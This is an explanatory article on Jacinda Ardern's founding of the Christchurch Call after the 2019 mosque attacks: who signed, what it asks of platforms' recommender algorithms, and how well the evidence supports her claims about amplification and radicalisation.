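# Jacinda Ardern's Founding of the Christchurch Call and Its Commitments on Algorithms

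## How did Ardern and Macron launch the Christchurch Call, and who signed it?

The Christchurch Call is a voluntary pledge by governments and internet companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, and Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019. Exactly two months earlier, a gunman had killed 51 people at two mosques in the New Zealand city of Christchurch and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. The pledge contains 25 commitments, none legally binding. Some are for governments, some are for "online service providers" (the Call's term for companies that host, rank or carry what users post), and some are for both together. Among other things, the companies promised to review how their algorithms direct users to violent extremist content. The name "Christchurch Call" now also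 refers to the community of supporters and the charity that has coordinated their work since 2024.

### The attack and the video

The gunman prepared an online audience before the attack. According to *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* (Bromell, 2021), he uploaded a 74-page manifesto to seven file-sharing sites and linked to them from his Facebook page at 1:26 pm on 15 March 2019. Two minutes later he posted on 8chan, an anonymous message board, asking its users to spread his message and make memes. He began shooting at 1:40 pm, during Friday prayer. He used a body camera to broadcast the first 17 minutes, at the Al Noor mosque, on Facebook Live, the company's live video service. Another 40 people suffered gunshot wounds.

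The video had fewer than 200 views during the live broadcast and about 4,000 in all before Facebook removed it, according to *Update on New Zealand*, a statement by the company's deputy general counsel (Sonderby, 2019). No user reported it until 12 minutes after the stream ended, and Facebook took it down only when the New Zealand police contacted the company. According to Bromell, the video was online for nearly an hour.

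Most of the damage came from copies of the video. Before Facebook knew about the video, an 8chan user had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook believed the video spread more widely from there, because many later copies carried traces of that one, such as the same bookmarks toolbar in a screen recording. According to the company's figures in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload in the first 24 hours, before anyone on the site saw them, and removed roughly 300,000 more after users had posted them.

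Together these make the "1.5 million copies" that people usually quote to show how far the video spread. Newshub (2019) reported that Ardern used the figure this way in Paris and added that YouTube had received one upload per second during the first day. But most of the 1.5 million were failed attempts to upload the video. Facebook did not say in either statement how many people watched the 300,000 copies that got through, which would be a more telling number. One hint of the scale is a screen grab from 22 April 2019, cited by Bromell, in which a single edited version on YouTube, a little over two minutes long, had 773,009 views.

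Facebook's software failed to detect the violence in the livestream, then failed to recognise altered copies of the video. The detection system was trained on thousands of examples, but Facebook had very few of footage like this. Rosen also worried that a more sensitive system would flag thousands of livestreamed video games, making real emergencies harder to find. Once Facebook had the original video, it made a "hash", a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise the same file or a close copy. But people filmed their screens, re-cut the footage and re-recorded it, some of them deliberately to defeat the matching. Facebook eventually blocked more than 800 visually distinct variants and resorted to matching the soundtrack.

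Rosen attributed the spread to organised re-uploaders, news outlets that aired the footage, and ordinary users who shared it out of support, curiosity or disgust. His explanation does not mention Facebook's own ranking software, but Bromell cites research suggesting that platforms' algorithms may at first have recommended the livestream as trending content. The Irish Times' *France, New Zealand launch call to action on extremist online content* reports that many New Zealanders, including Ardern, came across the video when it played automatically in their social media feeds. Their experience shows that feeds carried the video, but not how much further ranking spread it than a simple list of friends' latest posts would have.

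### Recommender algorithms, amplification and GIFCT

A recommender algorithm is the software that selects and orders the posts or videos each user sees. It typically uses past behaviour to predict what a user will click on, watch or share, and puts the likeliest items at the top. Amplification means that such a system shows content to more people, or more often, than a stated baseline would, such as a chronological feed. The baseline is necessary because a video can reach a million people whether a recommender promoted it or they went looking for it, and the view count alone is not enough to tell which happened.

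In 2019 the industry's joint work against terrorist material dealt with removal, not ranking. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in July 2017 to disrupt terrorist use of their services. Its main tool was, and still is, a shared database of hashes. When one member identifies a terrorist video, the others can recognise copies on their own platforms without sharing the video itself. After the Christchurch attack, the members pooled hashes for more than 800 distinct versions of the attack video. Hash-matching determines whether a file may stay on a platform, but it doesn't affect how a recommender treats the files that stay.

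### Two months to Paris

The censor's office in New Zealand classified footage of the attack as objectionable on 18 March, which made it illegal to possess or distribute there, but a national ban could do little about platforms run from California. Australia passed its own law after the attack. Munro reports in *Jacinda Ardern's Paris pitch a sign of tech giants' power* that lawyers and the technology industry widely criticized that law as rushed and ill-defined. Ardern sought a voluntary agreement that the companies would help to write and then sign alongside governments. "This is not just about regulation, but bringing companies to the table," she told CNN, as quoted in DW's *'Christchurch Call' launched against online extremism* (2019).

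The plan grew out of a telephone call between Ardern and Macron on 29 March, two weeks after the attack. France was a practical partner because many of the likely guests would already be in Paris on 15 May. France held the presidency of the G7 group of large advanced economies that year, and the group's digital ministers were due to meet in the city that day. Macron's second annual Tech for Good gathering, on the same day, was bringing the heads of more than 80 technology companies there. Macron had also worked on the issue before. In June 2017, after attacks in Manchester and London, he and the British prime minister Theresa May had adopted a joint plan against terrorist use of the internet, and by 2019 France had a draft law that would make platforms remove hate speech within 24 hours.

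Officials of the two governments drafted the pledge, and the companies' lawyers were closely involved. *After the Christchurch attacks, Twitter made a deal with Jacinda Ardern* (Clark, 2024) quotes Kara Hinesley, then head of public affairs for Twitter, on a meeting at Twitter's San Francisco headquarters between Ardern's team and the general counsels, chief legal officers and policy staff of the companies that signed. By her account, much of the discussion was about a "content incident protocol", under which a company that finds footage of an attack alerts the others and adds the hashes to the shared database. The companies already had tools for this part of the problem.

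Ardern said she limited the text to violent extremism to reach the widest possible consensus, because including hate speech would have started an argument about free expression. Some of that debate remained, since the text does not define "terrorist and violent extremist content". Civil society groups had a smaller part than the companies. They met Ardern in Paris the day before the summit, under the name Voices for Action, and complained afterwards that the summit had excluded them, along with academics, journalists and technical experts.

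On the eve of the meeting, Facebook announced that it would temporarily bar people who broke certain rules from using Facebook Live, and that repeat offenders could lose access to the site for good. Ardern welcomed the step and said a lot more work remained. The change was modest because it penalized only people Facebook had already caught, so someone with a clean record could still go live, and it did not change how Facebook ranked posts. In March, Rosen had rejected a stronger measure, a broadcast delay like the ones television stations use. He said Facebook carried millions of live videos a day and a delay would slow users' reports.

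Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not attend because of a scheduling conflict, though he had spoken to both leaders in the days before. Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who ran the company's communications, took his place at the Élysée, the French president's palace. Ardern told *Le Monde* that Zuckerberg's presence "would have been important".

### The first signatories

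The New Zealand Law Society's *Christchurch Call adopted by many nations* gives the full list as it stood on the day.

| How they joined | First signatories, 15 May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governments at the Paris meeting | New Zealand, France, Canada, Indonesia, Ireland, Jordan, Norway, Senegal, the United Kingdom and the European Commission |
| Governments that adopted the Call from afar | Australia, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden |
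| Companies | Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube |

In total, 17 countries, the European Commission and eight companies signed. Press counts from the time differ by one or so, mainly because some reporters counted the Commission as a country. The eight companies include Google and YouTube separately, though they have the same owner. Dailymotion, a video site, and Qwant, a search engine, are French and much smaller than the other companies. 8chan, where the first link to a copy of the attack video had appeared, did not sign.

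*The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership*, a commentary from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab research group in Washington, called the pledge the first major multilateral statement signed by both governments and big Silicon Valley companies. The joint signing was new because the two had previously made separate declarations about terrorism online, governments at the G7 and the G20 among other places, and companies through GIFCT.

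### Why the United States declined, and then joined

The United States did not sign, although five of the seven businesses had their headquarters there. The White House said that it would "continue to support the overall goals" of the Call, and that promoting "credible, alternative narratives" was the primary means of defeating terrorist messaging.

The United States objected on free speech grounds. The First Amendment prevents the government from suppressing most speech, including much extremist speech, but leaves private companies free to remove what they like. A platform can therefore delete a video under its own rules without raising a constitutional question, but a government that joins a pact to get such videos deleted comes closer to raising one, because official pressure on a private publisher can amount to censorship. Tom Rogan argued along these lines in the *Washington Examiner*,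 and gave footage of war on YouTube as an example of what the Call might lead platforms to remove. Nick Gillespie of the libertarian magazine *Reason* objected more broadly to governments and corporations deciding together which speech is acceptable.

DFRLab criticised the official reasons as unspecified and saw the refusal as a retreat from earlier American counterterrorism pledges. The legal risk looks small, since a non-binding text cannot override a constitution. The critics' wider worry is more substantial, and people who sympathised with the Call's aims shared it. The Voices for Action statement, which Bromell summarises, objected that each state could decide for itself what counts as terrorism and use the label against political opponents, journalists or minorities. It also objected to governments leaving the regulation of speech to companies' terms of service, which courts do not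 review as they do laws. Bromell adds that companies facing heavy fines tend to remove too much. Fast deletion can also destroy footage of the kind that the International Criminal Court and European prosecutors have used as evidence to bring charges.

The Call's text partly guards against signatories using it to justify censorship. It treats freedom of expression as fundamental and describes a free, open and secure internet as a great benefit to society. The commitment to prevent uploads and remove material requires companies to act "in a manner consistent with human rights and fundamental freedoms" and to respect users' right of appeal. Governments must accept these principles to join, and Ardern conceded in 2023 that this condition complicates membership for some of them. Under this wording, no signatory can claim that the Call required it to censor. But the text doesn't define the content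 to be removed or set up a body to rule on breaches, so each signatory judges its own conduct.

The suspicion continued after the launch. In May 2024 the Taxpayers' Union, a New Zealand lobby group, alleged that the Call's civil society advisory network had pressed its advisers to stifle reports critical of member governments. Its statement appeared on Scoop as *Luxon Must Rule Out Taxpayer Funding For “fatally Compromised” Christchurch Call*. The charge deserves some caution because it was second-hand and came from a group campaigning against public money for the Call.

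The United States changed its position under President Joe Biden. His press secretary, Jen Psaki, announced on 7 May 2021 that the country would join, a week before the leaders held the Call's second anniversary summit by video. The Constitution had not changed since the United States refused in 2019, which suggests that the refusal was more a political choice than a legal necessity. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that gathers economic data and sets standards, declared its support the week after the summit, according to Scoop's *OECD Joins Christchurch Call To Action*.

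### Later joiners and the latest count

The largest single expansion came in September 2019, when Ardern announced at the United Nations in New York that 31 more countries had joined, along with UNESCO (the UN's cultural agency) and the Council of Europe (the continent's main human rights organisation). McCulloch, in *Christchurch Call*, names Denmark, Mexico, Sri Lanka and South Korea among the new countries and puts the new total at 48 countries. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade instead counted 32 new supporters and 58 in total, including companies. The lists add up to 33 and 59, and the difference of one is probably a counting error.

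At the same meeting Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook, who then chaired GIFCT, presented the companies' plan to turn the consortium into an independent organisation with its own staff and a wider remit covering violent extremism as well as terrorism. GIFCT has since grown, and had 44 member companies in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). Membership of GIFCT is separate from support for the Call, and the two lists only partly overlap.

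Zoom and the gaming platform Roblox joined the Call in 2022, soon after a gunman livestreamed a mass shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. By then more than 55 governments and 12 online service providers supported it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Zoom and Roblox join the Christchurch Call*. OpenAI, Anthropic, the chat platform Discord and the video site Vimeo joined on 10 November 2023 at a summit in Paris. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic extended the Call to companies whose products can generate extremist material as well as carry it, though Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which also develop AI models, had been in the Call since 2019. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) cited an estimate of around 5,000 AI-generated items of such material a week from Tech Against Terrorism, which helps platforms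 deal with it.

The latest dated count of participants comes from 14 May 2024, when Macron and Christopher Luxon, by then New Zealand's prime minister, announced the Christchurch Call Foundation, the charity that took over coordination from the two governments. In their announcement, published by Scoop as *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, they counted 19 companies and 56 governments as supporters, and said the Call also worked with over 50 civil society groups and 13 partner organisations.

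No government or company appears to have formally left. Twitter seemed the most likely to leave after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and laid off about half of its staff, including much of the team that had dealt with the Call. Ardern said the relationship was in "unknown territory". In December 2022 Macron announced that Musk had confirmed Twitter's participation, and Paul Ash, the New Zealand official in charge of the Call, told the NZ Herald that this matched what his own contacts at the company had said. Twitter, by then renamed X, was still listed as a member in April 2024.

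The American position is less clear. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including two that work in the same field as the Call, the Global Counterterrorism Forum and the Freedom Online Coalition (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The Call is not on the list, but that is weak evidence of continued support, because the review behind the order concerned treaties and intergovernmental organisations, and the Call is a voluntary pledge that a charity now coordinates.

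Signatories also have virtually no reporting requirements, as Axios pointed out in 2023, and a company can cut its moderation staff while keeping its name on the list. Google and Meta remained signatories even though they sent nobody to the Paris summit that November. Macron told the BBC that "they don't want to play anymore" (Witton, 2023, *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows*). In October 2026, Ash, who now runs the foundation, wrote that some of the forums that had shaped online safety were struggling to sustain participation, and that attention and money had moved to artificial intelligence (Ash, 2026, *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*).

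## What does the Call ask platforms to do about their algorithms?

Of the 25 commitments that governments and companies adopted in Paris, five are for governments, seven for online service providers and 13 for both. Two of the 25 deal directly with algorithms that lead people to extremist content. In the sixth company commitment, each company promises to review its own systems. In the second joint commitment, companies and governments promise to use shared information about what algorithms do to develop ways of steering people away from such content. The five government commitments do not mention algorithms, so no government promised to inspect or regulate them.

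Most of the other company commitments are about removing terrorist and violent extremist content. Companies promise to try to stop uploads of it, take down what gets through, enforce their own rules against it and report how much they remove. If all this worked perfectly, recommenders would have no such content to recommend, so the algorithm commitment matters most when moderators have missed something or when a chain of permitted videos leads someone to one that breaks the rules.

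### What each company promised

The French Foreign Ministry's official English text, *The Christchurch Call to Action*, commits companies to review "the operation of algorithms and other processes" that may spread terrorist and violent extremist content. "Other processes" extends the review beyond ranking software and would also cover notifications, autoplay, or a trending page that staff edit by hand. The official French text, *Appel à l'action de Christchurch*, instead has companies examine "les formules des algorithmes" (the algorithms' formulas). A company can learn from a formula what the system rewards, such as viewing time, but it has to study the system in operation to find out what people end up watching.

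The review covers systems that "drive users towards" the content, which concerns what a person is led to watch, and systems that "amplify" it, which concerns how many people see it. A list of suggestions might lead a few people, step by step, from political commentary to a terrorist group's videos without adding much to those videos' total views. A trending page might show footage of an attack to a million people who never watch anything like it again. The Call joins the two phrases with "and/or", so the review covers systems that have either effect. But the Call gives no baseline for measuring amplification, and it also uses "amplify" in two government commitments about news coverage of attacks.

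Companies are to look for "possible intervention points", a phrase the text does not explain. It presumably means any stage where a change would alter what users see. For example, a company could keep a suspect clip out of the pool the recommender chooses from, lower its ranking, or leave its ranking unchanged and show a warning before it.

The duty to make changes applies only "where this occurs". The French version says "lorsque ces phénomènes sont constatés", meaning when someone has observed these effects. In practice that is the company, since the text gives nobody else a role in the review. A company that reviews its algorithms thoroughly is therefore more likely to have to make changes than one that barely looks. In both languages, making changes is grammatically a purpose of the review rather than a separate promise. A company that found a problem and did nothing would defeat that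 purpose and could hardly claim to have kept its word, though a very small change might be enough.

The remaining measures are optional, because both sentences that describe them begin "This may include". Companies may promote "credible, positive alternatives or counter-narratives", build mechanisms for reporting, and use algorithms to redirect users. Redirection already existed in 2019. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Response to the Christchurch Call* gives the example of Jigsaw, a research arm of Google, which used advertising software to show counter-messages to young people at risk of radicalisation. But according to *CIS’ Comments to the Christchurch Call* (Rajwade, Hickok and Peedikayil, 2019), nobody had assessed whether redirection worked, and experts had questioned both the effectiveness and the ethics of counter-narratives. It was therefore sensible not to make either measure compulsory.

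### The protection for trade secrets

Companies would design the optional reporting mechanisms with other groups, without compromising trade secrets or weakening their practices through "unnecessary disclosure".

It is unclear what the mechanisms would report. In English, "reporting" can mean publishing information or flagging a video to a moderator. The French word, "signalement", suggests flagging, and the French text uses a different term, "rapports publics", for the public reports on removal. Yet flagging a video would not expose how a recommender works, so a mechanism for it would hardly need a trade-secrets clause. The text has no rule about which language prevails. If "reporting" does mean flagging, the company commitment has no provision, even an optional one, for telling the public what a review found.

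Platforms have good reasons to keep some details secret. A competitor could copy a ranking system, and extremists who knew exactly how a platform demotes their videos could adapt them, much as people re-cut the Christchurch footage to defeat hash-matching. But these reasons apply much less to a system's results than to its design. A company could publish the share of views of extremist clips that came from its recommendations without revealing any code. The text does not specify who decides which disclosures are unnecessary, so the company decides.

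### The joint commitment

Governments and companies also promise to develop "effective interventions, based on trusted information sharing about the effects" of algorithms and other processes. The aim is again to redirect users. Governments can contribute little without the companies' records of what each user saw and clicked on. The text sets no minimum for what companies must share and no rule on whether researchers or the public may see it.

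The English text also differs from the French here, since "trusted" suggests a confidential exchange within a chosen group, while "fiables" means reliable. A private briefing could count as "trusted" even if governments had no way to check the figures.

The commitment covers sharing only the effects of algorithms, and the sharing includes governments. Some press coverage made it sound bolder. The New Zealand political reporter Jo Moir wrote from Paris that the companies had agreed to share "the effects of algorithm secrets with each other". Two years later, a member of the Call's civil society advisory network, writing in Just Security's *On Christchurch Call Anniversary, a Step Closer to Eradicating Terrorism Online?* (2021), still could not tell how much companies would be willing to share.

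### A hypothetical example

Suppose a video platform reviews its "watch next" list. It finds that of every million people who start with ordinary political commentary, 3,000 reach a clip praising a terrorist attack within ten recommendations. It estimates that 1,000 of those 3,000 would have found such clips anyway by searching.

| Stage | What the text requires | What the company decides | What outsiders would learn |
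|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Examine the list, because it may lead viewers to such clips | When to do it, and which clips count as violent extremist | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |
| Finding | Look for possible intervention points | Whether to compare the 3,000 with the 1,000, and whether the difference matters | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |
| Change | Change the list if it leads viewers to the clips | What to change, by how much, and whether to test the result | Perhaps a visible difference in the list |
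| Removal | Take the clips down and report publicly on removals | How to detect and classify them | How many clips the company removed, and of what kind |
| Joint work | Share information about the list's effects and help develop ways to redirect viewers | How much to share, and in what detail | Nothing, unless the participants agree to publish |

The platform does not have to report the extra 2,000 viewers publicly. The commitment on public reporting covers the "quantity and nature" of content that companies detect and remove, not how people came to watch it. The platform could publish an excellent removal report every year while its list kept directing people to new clips.

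### How officials summarised the promise

Ardern's statement on the day of the launch, in Scoop's *Christchurch Call to eliminate extremist online content* (2019), described the measure as "reviewing how companies’ algorithms direct users to violent extremist content". She left out the changes that are supposed to follow the review, but went further than the Call's text by assuming that algorithms direct users to such content. The text says only that they "may".

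The French Embassy in Brunei published a summary that mostly follows Ardern's statement word for word, but it replaces "reviewing" with "ensuring" that algorithms do not direct users to violent extremist content. This wording promises a result, so the platform in the example above would break the promise as soon as the list sent one viewer to one clip, however thorough its review had been. Anyone who judges the Call by the embassy's wording will find the companies in breach of a promise that none of them signed.

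### Was the wording too weak?

The algorithm commitment has no deadline, no measure of success, no outside auditor and no penalty. In *The Christchurch Call* (2019), Global Partners Digital welcomed the review of algorithms but complained that the Call had "no means of follow up or monitoring". Rajwade and her co-authors, at the Centre for Internet and Society in India, also welcomed it, but wanted signatories to publish timeframes and progress reports, and companies to let users opt out of recommendations altogether.

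The criticism is accurate about the text, though the founders did follow up. In Paris, Ardern asked the companies to report their progress regularly to governments. About a year and a half later, New Zealand and France ran a consultation on supporters' work, which they published as *Christchurch Call community consultation*, but the text still gave nobody the power to check what the companies reported.

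A second objection is that the Call does not define its key terms. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, asked who would define them, and noted that Jordan and Spain, both signatories, had used anti-terror measures to silence speech. Access Now (2019), another digital rights group, added that Jordan had prosecuted journalists under its terror laws for critical reporting. The lack of definitions affects algorithms as well as removal. A company that defines violent extremism narrowly will find that its recommender rarely leads users to it, while one that defines it broadly may demote lawful dissent without deleting anything or telling the person who posted it.

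Two months was probably too short to agree on a global definition, and Global Partners Digital accepted that the Call was the wrong place to write one. But it wanted the text at least to warn against using the terms to restrict legitimate speech. Guidelines for the Call's later crisis protocol show that such a limit was possible. As Rajwade and her co-authors quote them, the guidelines describe the kind of violence that counts as a terrorist attack and exclude political speech and protest, without setting a common definition.

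Critics also objected that the term "online service providers" could include companies that run the internet's infrastructure, such as domain name registrars. This is a serious problem for the commitments on removal, but it matters much less for the algorithm commitment because registrars don't rank content in feeds.

Civil society groups had little chance to fix any of this. According to Access Now, those at the Voices for Action meeting received the text two working days beforehand, and the organisers wanted their views on how to carry it out, not on what it should say. The Internet Governance Project, whose members attended, reported that some participants in Paris thought the real problem was algorithms promoting the content, which removal would not stop. Those participants might have pressed for a stronger commitment on ranking, but it was not a priority for civil society as a whole.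 The groups' joint statement, EFF's *Civil Society Positions on Christchurch Call Pledge* (2019), has 14 points for discussion, and none is about recommender algorithms. They deal mostly with definitions, oversight, upload filters and the automated removal of lawful material. An earlier invitation would probably have changed those parts of the Call more than the algorithm commitment.

Other critics thought the Call avoided the cause of the problem. Claire Fernandez of the European network EDRi argued in *Christchurch call − pseudo-counter-terrorism at the cost of human rights?* (2019) that the text left out any challenge to the companies' business model to get them to sign. Platforms earn money from advertising, she wrote, and polarising or violent content increases that revenue. In *The Christchurch Call* (2020), Hoverd, Salter and Veale feared that companies would gain good publicity from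 working with governments while escaping scrutiny of how they profit from hate. The text does leave some room to address this. If a recommender favours extremist clips because it rewards viewing time, that reward is an obvious intervention point. But a company can also keep the reward and change something that matters less to its profits.

### The case for a voluntary text

Ardern wanted the companies to take part because governments needed their technical knowledge, and a voluntary text could persuade them to join. Some critics of the Call's wording still preferred it to existing and proposed laws. Access Now found it more measured than Australia's new law and the European Union's proposed regulation on terrorist content. The Dangerous Speech Project called the Call "largely vague and symbolic", but still thought it better than trying to force companies to remove everything harmful. It cited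 a German law with fines of up to 50 million euros, which, according to a 2018 report, had not helped eliminate extremist content.

Signing the Call did not rule out legislation either. One of the government commitments allows for "regulatory or policy measures" that respect human rights. *Two Calls for Tech Regulation* (Douek, 2019) notes that a report the French government had commissioned on regulating social networks came out in Paris within days of the Call.

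The objections also conflict. Heavy penalties for amplifying content that nobody has defined would push companies to demote anything doubtful, the kind of censorship York and others feared. That is a good argument against fines, but it does not explain why the text lacks a deadline for the reviews or a public statistic on how often recommendations lead to extremist clips.

The companies may have been unwilling to go that far. On the day they signed, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter published nine steps for carrying out the Call, in Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content* (2019). They promised regular transparency reports on detection and removal, with "a reasonable and explainable methodology", but none of the nine steps mentions recommendations.

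## How did Ardern describe amplification, and does the evidence bear her out?

Ardern combined three claims about social media: that platforms spread the Christchurch video, that recommender algorithms lead people toward extremist material, and that seeing such material helps to radicalise them. These claims need separate evidence, because a platform can spread a video widely without leading viewers to similar material, and a recommender can lead people to extremist videos without radicalising them. The evidence is strongest for the spread of the video, partial for recommenders, and weakest for radicalisation.

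### Her statements from 2019 to 2023

Ardern first focused on the platforms' responsibility for what they carry. In *Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern's House Statement on Christchurch mosques terror attack*, delivered to Parliament on 19 March 2019, she said of them, "They are the publisher. Not just the postman." A publisher, unlike a postman, chooses what to print and answers for it. She did not apply the comparison to ranking, though ranking is also a kind of editorial choice. She said that hateful ideas were old but their "form of distribution" was new, and that she did not yet have all the answers.

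Ardern's New York Times article, *How To Stop The Next Christchurch Massacre*, came out shortly before the Paris summit in May 2019. It is about the video and never mentions algorithms. Ardern recalled how the footage had autoplayed in people's feeds, but wrote that one could quantify its reach and not its impact. She did give a figure for distress, writing that 8,000 people who had seen the video called mental health lines in New Zealand in the first week and a half.

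Ardern also didn't mention algorithms in her speech to the Tech for Good summit in Paris on 15 May. She said that no one has "the right to broadcast murder" and blamed a man who had exploited social media's "openness and accessibility" (Ardern, 2019). She used "amplified" only approvingly, to describe how an idea can travel beyond a person's own borders. Her official statement on the launch that day did mention algorithms. So the claim about recommenders was in the pledge and in her summary of it, but not in her two main public arguments for the pledge.

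She took up that claim more fully after the Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack reported in 2020. On 14 May 2021 she said, with heavy hedging, that the Commission had shown how the attacker accessed content that "led to what you could assume could be further radicalisation", according to RNZ's *Plan for Christchurch Call to target social media algorithms welcomed* (2021). The Otago Daily Times' *PM says to fight hate, study social media algorithms* reports that, after the Call's virtual summit the next day, she said the "existence of algorithms themselves is not necessarily the problem" and that what mattered was whether companies used them ethically.

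Republic World's *Jacinda Ardern calls for 'ethical algorithms' in push against violent extremism online* (2021) turned Ardern's phrase, "the ethical use of algorithms", into a slogan. According to The Leader, she wanted companies to use the same systems for "positive interventions", but she did not explain what they should change in their ranking. She said many platforms had changed significantly since the attack, so evidence about a recommender in 2021 may not hold for the one the attacker used.

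Her language grew firmer in 2022. RNZ's *Slaves to the algorithm?* (2022) reports that in May she asked on television how to deter people from "going down those rabbit holes", a phrase that usually means a chain of recommendations in which each video is more extreme than the last. Later that month she told Harvard graduates that algorithms make choices for people about what they see. At best this made their experience personalised, she said, and "at worst it means it can be radicalized" (Harvard Gazette, 2022). This was her strongest statement, though she said only that this can happen, not how often it does. According to The Harvard Crimson (2022), she then asked companies to start by being transparent about how their algorithms work and "the outcomes they deliver".

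Later that year, at Chatham House, a London policy institute, she said that feeds are curated "sometimes by choices made by the user, but sometimes not", Lucire reports. In September, she announced the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a project to give outside researchers access to platforms' data. She said it "won't tell us all we need to know" about the outcomes algorithms were driving, but would help researchers get the data to answer those questions, according to Newshub. She still assumed that algorithms drove outcomes, but she conceded that outsiders did not know enough about which ones.

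Ardern kept to this position after leaving office. In a June 2023 Washington Post article, *There's a model for governing AI. Here it is*, she wrote that the project was meant to improve access to the data needed to design measures against "radicalization to violence". She also corrected her 2019 statement that Facebook had "taken down" 1.5 million copies of the video to "blocked or removed", which is accurate. GZERO Media's *Jacinda Ardern on AI's role in countering extremism online* reports her saying, similarly, that AI could disrupt extremism or "increase radicalization".

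Over these four years, Ardern stated as fact that the video spread. She took for granted that recommenders can lead people to extremist material, and asked for research on how they do it. She offered radicalisation as a reasonable assumption.

Facebook's own figures show that Ardern was right about the video if amplification simply means spread. It is less certain that ranking spread the video further than a chronological feed would have. David Shanks, New Zealand's chief censor at the time of the attack, thought it did. He told RNZ in 2022 that the platforms had been "fighting their own machines", which were distributing material because people reacted to it. That is a plausible description of engagement-based ranking, but Shanks added that outsiders do not know in detail how the algorithms work, and no platform has published the comparison with a chronological feed that would test his view.

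### What the Royal Commission found about YouTube

The attacker told the Royal Commission of Inquiry that he rarely commented on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube was "a far more significant source of information and inspiration". The Commission thought his account fitted the evidence, which showed more substantial use of YouTube than of message boards such as 4chan and 8chan. It wrote that all this material may have contributed to his actions and that "indeed, it is plausible to conclude that it did". It also thought that far-right communities and material online had probably affected his thinking. The attacker told the Commission that he had also followed YouTube tutorials to modify his guns.

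The Commission did not establish whether he reached the videos through YouTube's suggestions, through searches, or through links that other people posted on 4chan. Its terms of reference barred it from inquiring into media platforms, and it had "no doubt" that he had done much more online than it could reconstruct. The Commission said it had seen no sign of "personalised encouragement", but this was part of its case that he had acted alone, and it does not show that YouTube's recommender played no part.

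A recommender is unlikely to have started his radicalization. According to the Commission, he expressed racist ideas from a young age, began to think politically at about 12, and told his mother that he had used 4chan since he was 14. He turned 12 around 2002, and YouTube did not open until 2005. Its videos may still have hardened his views or directed them at new targets.

Ardern responded by quoting the attacker's remark about YouTube, which she correctly attributed to him, and said she would make the point "directly to the leadership of YouTube", according to the New Statesman (2020). The company replied that it remained committed to removing violent extremism and hate speech, The Hill reported. The reply did not address recommendations. Lawfare noted that the public backlash after the report centred on YouTube, although Facebook groups had also been part of the attacker's online life.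 Press summaries also overstated the Commission's conclusions. The Leader, for example, called it a "key finding" that he had been radicalised on YouTube and other online spaces.

Researchers at the University of Auckland have since challenged the Commission's account. In The Conversation in 2024, they described how a team of four reviewed thousands of anonymous posts on 4chan's politics board. The team matched the time and country of posts with the attacker's travels, and looked for personal details and his characteristic grammatical errors. They found that by 2015 he was calling for violence against people of colour in places of worship. In March and August 2018, in threads about mosques in the South Island, he wrote "Soon" and said he had a plan. They concluded that the 4chan community had been crucial in his radicalisation. Two of the researchers, Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski, present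 later findings in their book *He Told Us* (2026), which draws on 400 previously undiscovered posts over five years, according to the University of Auckland's *Christchurch terror attack* (2026).

Rogers (2026), in *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?*, criticised the chief commissioner for taking the attacker's evidence about his posting at face value. The criticism seems fair, because the attacker had lied in his manifesto and to the police, which made his account of his own influences unreliable. The researchers' method also has limits. They identified anonymous posts from circumstantial clues, and even if he posted on 4chan every day, he could still have spent his evenings on YouTube.

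If they are right about 4chan, the attack is a weak example of what Ardern feared from algorithms. 4chan shows everyone who opens a board the same threads, ordered mainly by latest reply, rather than building a personal feed. The influence there came from other users. A coroner may yet add to the evidence. Windley (2022), in *Decision of Coroner B Windley as to Scope of Issues for Inquiry*, chose to examine whether online activity had played a material role in the attacker's radicalisation, mainly between 2014 and 2017. In October 2025 the inquest's second phase, on how he got his guns, was still part-heard, according to RNZ's *Christchurch mosque attack terrorist can be called as inquest witness* (2025).

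### Do recommenders lead people to extremist content?

One man's history cannot show how recommendation algorithms affect people in general. Most of the research on that question concerns YouTube, and it offers less support than Ardern's language suggests for the idea that recommendations lead users to increasingly extreme content.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analyzed the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right viewers were a small and stable share of those who watched news on the site, and the researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused their viewing. The period fits the Christchurch case, but browsing records show which pages people opened, not which recommendations YouTube offered them.

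Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) filled part of that gap in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They combined survey answers from 1,181 Americans in 2020 with data on what the participants watched and what YouTube recommended to them. A small group, who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, did most of the viewing of extremist channels. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived by links from other sites. Non-subscribers rarely saw or followed recommendations for such videos. But YouTube had announced in early 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" content, so the study describes the system after that change. The data also don't show how the subscribers first found the channels, and older recommendations may have led some of them there.

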